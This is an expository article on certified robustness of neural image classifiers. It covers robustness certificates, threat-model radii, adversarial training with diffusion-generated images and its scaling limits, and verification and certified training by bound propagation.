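# Certified robustness of neural classifiers, and whether generated training data lets it scale

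## What a robustness certificate says and how it is measured

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change below a stated size to a particular input can alter its predicted class. Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify photographs. Such a network takes in the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class (cat, ship, truck and so on), and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the labels on a large collection of example images.

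Neural classifiers work well on ordinary photographs. The standard network trained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) correctly classified 95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. But two research groups had by then independently found that changes too small to see can change such networks' predictions, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong.

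Anyone who has the network's weights can easily find an adversarial perturbation. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value, shifts all the values slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings the total change back within the permitted size if it exceeds it, and repeats this many times. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the network's classification, so a network can do well on noisy photographs and still fail against a deliberate search.

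### Why testing against known attacks falls short

A network's robustness is defined relative to a threat model, the set of input changes that a defence has to withstand. In this field, the set nearly always consists of all changes whose norm, a measure of size, is at most some number ε. The attacker usually has full knowledge of the network (the "white-box" setting). Evaluators can attack the network to measure its empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried.

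That figure depends on how good the attacks were. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, and notes that AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of complementary attacks, significantly lowered the figures of many models that had looked reliable. Attacks designed for a particular defence have lowered such figures far more. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness without a proof, and broke six completely and one partially. Seven of the nine relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient, which stops the search from finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences and broke them all, even though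 by then nearly all inventors of defences were testing them with attacks designed for that defence.

The pattern continued with *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), which cut one defence's robust accuracy on a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 test images from 62%, the figure under AutoAttack alone, to 11%. An empirical figure can also be too low if the attack exceeds the threat model's limits. This happened in the first version of the same evaluation, where one of the defence's inventors spotted a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than allowed.

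Tramèr and colleagues also held that nobody could automate this kind of work, because each defence needs its own attack. Results in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) weaken that claim. Several language models cut the accuracy of one self-study defence from 92.7% to below 1%, although other defences in the same set lost no accuracy.

Adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs attacked during training, has held up much better than other empirical defences, and Zhang and colleagues single it out as the exception among them. The leading CIFAR-10 model in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) kept 71.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and 71.00% after nine attacks run one after another. But we can't tell from such a figure whether the next attack will lower it by a tenth of a point or by fifty points. Athalye and colleagues point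 out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite list of failed attacks can show that, which is why a proof is desirable.

### Certificates and the accuracies built on them

A classifier f assigns each input x a predicted class f(x). It is ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. This property is defined for each input separately, so a network can be ε-robust at one photograph of a ship and not at another.

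A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the prediction is constant within a stated radius of that input. The certified radius is the largest change for which the certificate holds. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, expresses what must be proved as a minimisation. For an input x with predicted class y and a rival class j, the task is to find the smallest value of F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) over all x′ within distance ε of x, where F_y and F_j are the network's scores for the two classes. If that minimum is positive for every rival class, no change within ε can alter the prediction. A positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove this, and most practical methods compute such a bound rather than the exact value.

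The true robust radius of an input x is its distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A certificate gives a lower bound on this distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary can be no further away than the adversarial example. If an image has a certified radius of 0.2 and someone finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the true radius lies between those values, and a tighter certificate or a closer adversarial example can narrow the interval.

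The same squeeze applies to a whole test set. Four quantities matter:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- True robust accuracy at ε is the share that the network classifies correctly and at which it is in fact ε-robust. Usually nobody can compute this.
- Certified accuracy at ε is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate reaches ε. Papers also call it certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified robust accuracy (VRA).
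- Empirical robust accuracy, as above, is the share that survives the attacks tried.

For a deterministic proof the order is fixed. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy has a proof of robustness, so it also counts towards true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy can't be the larger of the two. Every input that counts towards true robust accuracy survives all permitted changes, including the handful that an attacker happened to try, so it also counts towards empirical robust accuracy. Hence

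certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy,

provided that all four refer to the same network, test inputs and threat model, and that the evaluators count the unmodified image among the attacks.

*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a large LOT network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone. LOT is a design whose layers cannot magnify a change to their input. The network reached 76.62% clean accuracy and 64.39% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Its true robust accuracy on the test images at that radius is therefore between 64.39% and 76.62%. For 12.23% of the test images, the network is correct but the proof does not reach the required radius. An attacker could change the network's prediction on some of these images. Others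 may be safe but unproved, and the two accuracies alone don't show which.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every image is trivially ε-robust at every input for every ε. Its clean accuracy and certified accuracy are both 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

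Certified accuracy counts an input only if the network both certifies it and classifies it correctly. Checking that the classification is correct requires the true label, which isn't available when the classifier is in use. Someone who runs a certified classifier on a new photograph gets a prediction and a radius, and has to infer from test results how often such predictions are correct.

Neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. A network trained with heavy augmentation (many distorted copies of its training images) might be very hard to fool even though nobody has a workable method of proving it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify. With two classes, it computes w·x + b and predicts according to the sign, so the exact Euclidean distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which takes almost no computation. But if the inputs lie close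 to the boundary, the certificates will be correct but cover only tiny perturbations. Much of the research in this field aims to train networks that are both robust and certifiable.

Deterministic methods never certify an input that is not robust, while probabilistic methods may do so with probability at most α, which the user sets in advance. This error comes from the method's random sampling, not from how typical the input is. With α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 non-robust inputs would produce at most ten false certificates on average. For probabilistic methods, the first inequality above therefore holds only with high probability.

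Certification methods also differ in what a failure to certify means. If a complete method returns "not verified", an adversarial example exists within the radius, whereas the same answer from an incomplete method means that the input may be vulnerable or the bound may have been too loose. A low certified accuracy from an incomplete method can therefore come from a fragile network or a weak proof, and one can't tell which from the percentage alone. Most large-scale work still uses incomplete methods because complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. The three main families of methods are bound propagation through an ordinary network, majority votes over noisy copies of the input, and networks built with a known limit on their sensitivity. Majority votes give probabilistic certificates, and the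 other two give deterministic ones.

### The benchmarks and the size of the radii

Most results use four image collections, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports on all of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 3,072 numbers, or coordinates. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs, which researchers commonly crop to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 coordinates.

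Most papers measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Image files normally store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1/255 is one grey level.

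The usual radii depend on the norm and the line of research. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares certified training methods at 2/255 and 8/255. For ℓ2, papers on networks with limited sensitivity usually report 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on the smaller datasets, and Hu and colleagues use radius 1 on ImageNet. Papers on noisy voting extend to larger radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), for example, reports CIFAR-10 results from 0.25 to 2.25. Benchmarks of empirical robustness, such as those in *VanillaBench* (2026), use ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet.

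An ℓ2 change of length ε spread equally over all d coordinates alters each by ε/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, a change of length 36/255 alters each coordinate by 36/√3,072, or about 0.65, of one grey level.

| Images | Threat model | Change per coordinate if spread evenly | Largest change to one coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.65 levels | 36 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 1.95 levels | 108 levels |
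| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 127.5 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | ℓ2, 1 | 0.66 levels | 255 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4 levels | 4 levels |

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 allows only small changes. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, it changes each by about 0.65 of a level. Image files store only whole levels, so an attacker who edits the stored file could change at most 1,296 values by one level each, or a single value by 36 levels. A radius of 1 on ImageNet is about seven times as large, but when spread evenly it allows nearly the same change per value, because the image has 49 times as many values.

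The ℓ∞ threat model at 8/255 is much harsher in one respect, because it lets the attacker move every value by 8 levels at once. That change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The ℓ∞ model is milder in another respect, because it forbids moving any single value by more than 8 levels. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other. A certificate at ℓ∞ 8/255 also covers all ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, and one at ℓ2 36/255 covers all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.65/255, but these converted guarantees are much weaker than the originals.

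The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 goes back at least to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), where it was chosen so that the set of permitted ℓ2 changes would have about the same volume as the ℓ∞ set at 2/255. The paper's conversion, ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR image, but about 62/255 if d counts all 3,072 coordinates. The 36/255 radius remained in use despite this discrepancy. Even equal volume would not make the threat models interchangeable. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball of the same volume share almost none of it, and *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) bounds the overlap at about 10⁻⁵⁷⁸. A certified accuracy therefore means little without its norm and radius, and 64% at ℓ2 36/255 cannot be ranked against 40% at ℓ∞ 8/255.

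Accuracy without extra data was much lower at the second setting. In runs by Altstidl and colleagues, SortNet, a network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, reached 53.38% clean and 39.72% certified accuracy. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so SortNet's clean accuracy is about 42 points lower, and its certified accuracy is about 14 points lower still. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training. That roughly fits SortNet but understates the LOT network's accuracy at its smaller radius.

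Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and the gap between them can shrink just because clean accuracy falls. A useful improvement has to come from proving robustness on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce millions more. Can training on these generated images close the gap?

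## Adversarial training with generated images, the result that raised expectations

Generated images first produced large gains in adversarial training, which improves empirical robustness but gives no certificates. Those gains raised hopes that the same images would also help certified networks.

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how badly the class scores fit an image's label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the problem as

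min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(F_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, δ the change to the image, F_θ the network's class scores and ℓ the loss. In practice, the training program alternates between the maximum and the minimum. For each batch of images it runs a short attack, typically ten steps of PGD, to find changes that make the loss large. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and attacks the next batch using the updated network.

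### Why adversarial training runs short of data

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network, a standard design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. It learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

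Longer training makes this worse. In a CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues at ℓ∞ 8/255, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% partway through training and had fallen to 48.6% by the end. On ImageNet at 4/255 it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. They call this robust overfitting. The best remedy they found was early stopping, or keeping the copy of the network that did best during training. With early stopping, the original PGD method matched nearly all the newer algorithms published as improvements on it. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights and distorted copies of the training images, did no better than early stopping. These results suggested that the problem was a shortage of data more than a poor algorithm.

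Schmidt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect such a shortage. They studied an artificial two-class problem whose inputs have d coordinates. Inputs of one class scatter around a mean vector μ and inputs of the other around −μ. The coordinates of μ are about 1 in size, but the random scatter σ in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, even though all d together nearly determine it. With high probability, a linear classifier has an error of at most 1% on clean inputs when its weight vector w is a single training example multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

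An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε can shift the score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. If w comes from one example, it consists mostly of scatter, and the shift is about εdσ. The useful part of the score is about d, so the attack succeeds once εσ exceeds about 1. Averaging n examples divides the scatter in w by √n and cuts the shift to about εdσ/√n, plus a remainder that is harmless if ε is small. The classifier is safe once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which for the largest permitted scatter is proportional to ε²√d.

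Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can succeed with far fewer examples. At that level of scatter, every learning algorithm has an expected error of nearly one half under attack if it trains on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. For a fixed ε, robust learning in this problem therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

For a CIFAR image √d is about 55, but this isn't an estimate of how much more data CIFAR-10 needs, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants and photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds. How much extra data robust learning needs also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to one of those values needs no more data for robust learning than for ordinary learning. More data also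 may not help, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that it can widen the gap between how well robust and standard models generalize.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts: how often the model misclassifies clean inputs, and how often an attack can change its prediction. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so unlabelled photographs can help to reduce it. They did help on CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best known model had 65.87% empirical robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. But the photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues therefore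 tried to generate the extra images from the original 50,000 training images.

### How the images are made, labelled and mixed

They obtained their best results with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to estimate original images from copies with various amounts of random noise added. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A class-conditional model also takes a class as input, so a user can request a ship or a cat.

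Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its content, and the FID compares the averages and spread of these numbers between generated and real images. A lower score is better, and 0 means these statistics match exactly.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used the following procedure on CIFAR-10:

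1. Take a class-conditional diffusion model that has learned from the 50,000 training images and nothing else.
2. Generate images for each class in about 20 denoising steps, and use the requested class as the label.
3. Filter the images, if the set is small. To get one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the best-scoring fifth of each class. They left larger sets unfiltered.
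4. Fill each training batch with 30% real and 70% generated images, or 20% and 80% if there are more than a million generated images, and run adversarial training on both kinds.

Gowal and colleagues had used an earlier diffusion model, DDPM, that did not take a class as input, so they labelled its images with an ordinary classifier that was 95.68% accurate on the test set. Even with a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, their larger network reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the previous best of 57.14%.

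Gowal and colleagues argue that the generated images help because they are varied and complement the training set, even though the diffusion model was trained only on images the classifier could have used directly. They took 10,000 images from each of several sources and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source. About 29% of the DDPM images were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image, so the model was not just reproducing its training set. With mixup, a common augmentation that blends pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. Even very crude images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class, and adding a million blurry samples drawn this way raised robust accuracy by 0.93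 points.

### Gains from one million to fifty million images

With one million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues reached 60.73% robust accuracy with a network of 36 million weights and 63.58% with one of 267 million. With 100 million images the figures were 63.38% and 66.10%. A hundred times as many images thus went with gains of about 2.5 points, and the images may not deserve all the credit, because training also went from 400 epochs to 2,000. (An epoch here is 50,000 images' worth of training, whatever the size of the generated set.)

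Wang and colleagues kept nearly the same training method and replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their best network, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy. It beat the previous best results on CIFAR-10 at this radius, including those of networks trained on extra photographs.

Poor image quality greatly reduced robustness. With only 5 denoising steps, EDM's images had an FID of 35.54 and the smaller network reached 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.82 and the robust accuracy was 63.35%. But FID is an unreliable guide when comparing different kinds of generator. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, images from StyleGAN2, which is not a diffusion model, had a better FID than the DDPM images (2.57 against 3.15) but produced a less robust classifier (58.17% against 60.73%).

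Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images, keeping the network at 36 million weights and training for 400 epochs each time. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the final checkpoint.

| Generated images | Best copy | Final copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
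| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears by 500,000 images, and the best copy gains only about 1.2 points from one million to 50 million. The last row overstates the data used, though, because most of the 50 million images never entered training. In 400 epochs the network processes 20 million images, of which at most 16 million are generated. The step from one million to ten million is a fairer test. It replaces images that the network trains on about 14 times each with images that it trains on once or twice, and the gain is 0.84 points.

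Generated images seem to help more when the network also trains for longer. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues raised the smaller network's final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30% by extending training from 400 epochs to 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 epochs to 800 brought no gain. A larger network also helped, so the jump to 70.69% came from a combination of better images, more images, longer training and more weights.

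### The scaling study and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to separate these factors and predict how far they could go. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. For perfect generated images it has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

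where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to real training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. For imperfect images, B and E depend on the FID, so poor images leave some loss that no amount of them can remove. The runs covered networks with 6 to 316 million weights, datasets of 5 to 100 million images, and FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The networks saw nearly every image only once, which avoids the problem with the 50-million row above.

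According to the fitted law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training budget. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images and got 71.59%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any real images.

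Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run used 300 million different generated images, repeating some for a total of 500 million. It took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute partly because each step includes an attack on the model. They estimate that each step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

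The law predicts that further scaling will raise robust accuracy only slowly, and that it will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors in use at the time. This estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. But even if it is far off, nobody will get there just by scaling up this recipe.

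Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the predicted ceiling is near 90% rather than 100% because some attacks change what a picture shows. Three people classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. If we assume that they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object or showed something else. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

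I would not put much weight on how close the two 90% figures are, since all three viewers belonged to the research team. The adjusted score also favors the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong. Still, the study gives good reason to think that ℓ∞ 8/255 is too large a radius for some CIFAR-10 images, and that 100% is the wrong target at that radius.

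*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) builds on adversarial training with generated images, which it calls the state of the art, and adds a second training signal from the diffusion model's internal representations of images. It reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In its CIFAR-10 tests, with up to 50 million generated images, using more images remained important.

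### Why these accuracies are not guarantees

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, including those that produce certified networks, so it was reasonable to hope that generated images would raise certified accuracy too. They did, but certified accuracy stopped rising at about one million images in the networks with limited sensitivity that Altstidl and colleagues trained.

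Like any empirical figure, the 73.71% could fall under a better attack. More data cannot remove this uncertainty, because training also relies on an attack. PGD finds a harmful change to each image, but not necessarily the most harmful one, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on that loss, which an attack cannot provide.

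## Checking an ordinary network by bound propagation

Bound propagation is the usual way to get an upper bound on an ordinary network's worst-case loss. A program starts from the set of permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every output they can produce. If the true class has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the network is robust at that image. Computing the region exactly takes too long for large networks. Looser regions are quick to compute, but they are usually too loose to prove robustness unless the network was trained with them in mind.

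### Why an exact check can take exponential time

Most image classifiers alternate two kinds of operation. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. An activation function is then applied to each resulting number. The most common one, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron is therefore either active, passing z on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0.

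If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a standard solver could quickly find the smallest gap between two class scores under an ℓ∞ threat model. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that, in practice, this growth limits solvers that go through the combinations one by one to very small networks.

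They also argued that no cleverer method is likely to avoid this difficulty in general, because the underlying decision problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but every known method of finding them can take exponential time, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. A search for an ℓ∞ adversarial example has this form because each pixel value must stay within ε of the original and a rival class must score at least as high as the true one.

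The argument translates a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum over n clauses equals n exactly when all of them hold. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

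The original NP-completeness proof, by Katz and colleagues, had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof has to force each one close to 0 or 1. It required max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ for a very small δ, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which satisfies this. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 would work, since between 0 and 1 this happens only at the two ends. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs the proof and shows that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a missing limit on how long a solution can be when written out, and finds no reason to doubt the original claim.

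NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' solver proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Image classifiers are far larger. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-layer network common in this line of research, and its layer sizes imply about 230,000 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10.

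### Interval arithmetic and what it loses

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest kind of bound propagation. It gives each neuron a range, described by a centre c and a radius r. For an ℓ∞ threat model, the centre at the input is the image x itself and the radius is ε in every coordinate. A linear layer changes them to

centre: Wc + b, radius: |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Each input to the layer can shift an output by at most its own radius times the size of its weight, and the formula adds these shifts as if they all pushed the same way. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program can simply apply it to both ends of each range, which then run from ReLU(c − r) to ReLU(c + r).

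The final layer computes the difference F_y − F_j between the scores of the true class and each rival, and the image is certified if the range for every difference lies above zero. According to De Palma and colleagues, the procedure takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

The ranges always contain the true values, so the method is sound, but they can be much too wide. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and its output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0. For x = 1 and ε = 0.1, each neuron lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. These bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, although they are always equal.

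This kind of error can prevent a robust prediction from being certified. Suppose the network adds 0.1 to the output and uses the result as the margin between two classes. The margin is then 0.1 for every input, so no change can alter the prediction. But the computed range is −0.1 to 0.3, and because it includes negative margins, the method can't certify the prediction. In a deep network the errors compound, because each layer treats its inputs as independent when they all depend on the same image. De Palma and colleagues have to start training from specially chosen small weights to keep the ranges from growing rapidly from one layer to the next.

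### Splitting on neurons

More careful methods, such as CROWN, track some of the dependence between neurons. They bound each neuron above and below by linear functions, whose terms can cancel in later layers. In the example above, both neurons are active throughout the range, so each equals x and the difference is exactly x − x = 0.

Linear bounds become loose when a neuron could be either active or inactive. For example, suppose the same network is checked at x = 0, again with ε = 0.1. Over this range ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 0.05, so the difference of the two neurons is bounded between −0.05 and 0.05. This interval is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but the true difference is always 0. Splitting the inputs into two cases shows this. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the difference is x − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both neurons give 0. These cases cover every permitted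 input, so the output is exactly 0 throughout the range.

Branch and bound applies this idea to whole networks:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over each rival class. If all the bounds are positive, the image has a certificate.
2. Otherwise, search for an adversarial example. If the search succeeds, the image is not robust.
3. If neither step settles the matter, choose a neuron that might be active or inactive, and divide the problem into one case for each.
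4. Repeat for each case. The image has a certificate once every case has one.

The procedure must eventually end, because a network is linear once every neuron's state is known, but it may have to check exponentially many cases first. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the solver of Katz and colleagues similarly, as sometimes splitting a ReLU into its two states and otherwise trying to repair violated constraints.

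De Palma and colleagues first try interval arithmetic and CROWN, and use branch and bound only on images that remain undecided. They allow up to 1,800 seconds per image and sometimes stop sooner if success looks unlikely. If every image used the full time, 10,000 test images would take about 208 days on one machine. Images still undecided when time runs out count as uncertified, so in practice even a complete method gives only a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

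Networks produced by ordinary adversarial training are particularly hard to check. De Palma and colleagues say that nobody can obtain guarantees for them in a feasible time. Researchers therefore now use bound propagation to train networks as well as to check them.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training uses the computed bounds to build a loss. Let m_j be the lower bound on the margin F_y − F_j over rival class j. For the usual classification loss, called cross-entropy, the certified loss is

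L_ver = log(1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−m_j)).

The ordinary loss has the same form but uses the actual margins instead of the bounds. The loss increases as a margin shrinks, so L_ver is at least as large as the loss on any permitted version of the image. The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv, the loss on an attacked image, and L_ver.

Minimising L_ver adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions are correct and its intervals are narrow. Training on the full radius from the start is unstable, so the program raises the radius gradually from 0 in a phase called ramp-up. In the CIFAR-10 runs of De Palma and colleagues at 8/255, the first epoch uses the ordinary loss, the radius rises to its target over the next 80 epochs, and it stays there for the remaining 179.

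Melis and colleagues note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with linear bounds has consistently done worse than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. They cite an explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

Training on intervals alone makes a network easy to certify but costs a great deal of clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues found that they could reduce this cost with a simple mixture, which they call MTL-IBP:

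L = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. For values in between, the mixture may be smaller than the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a separate program computes them from the trained weights.

The best α depends on the radius. De Palma and colleagues used 0.004 at 2/255, which gave the interval loss very little weight, and 0.5 at 8/255. They also found that, contrary to a common assumption, a training loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give a better network. They approximated the worst-case loss with a bound from 15 seconds of branch and bound per rival class. On images held out from training, the best networks at 2/255 came from losses that overestimated this approximation, and the best at 8/255 came from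 losses that underestimated it.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results from their comparison. SortNet, the network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, is not trained by bound propagation.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training alone | 68.06% | 56.18% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
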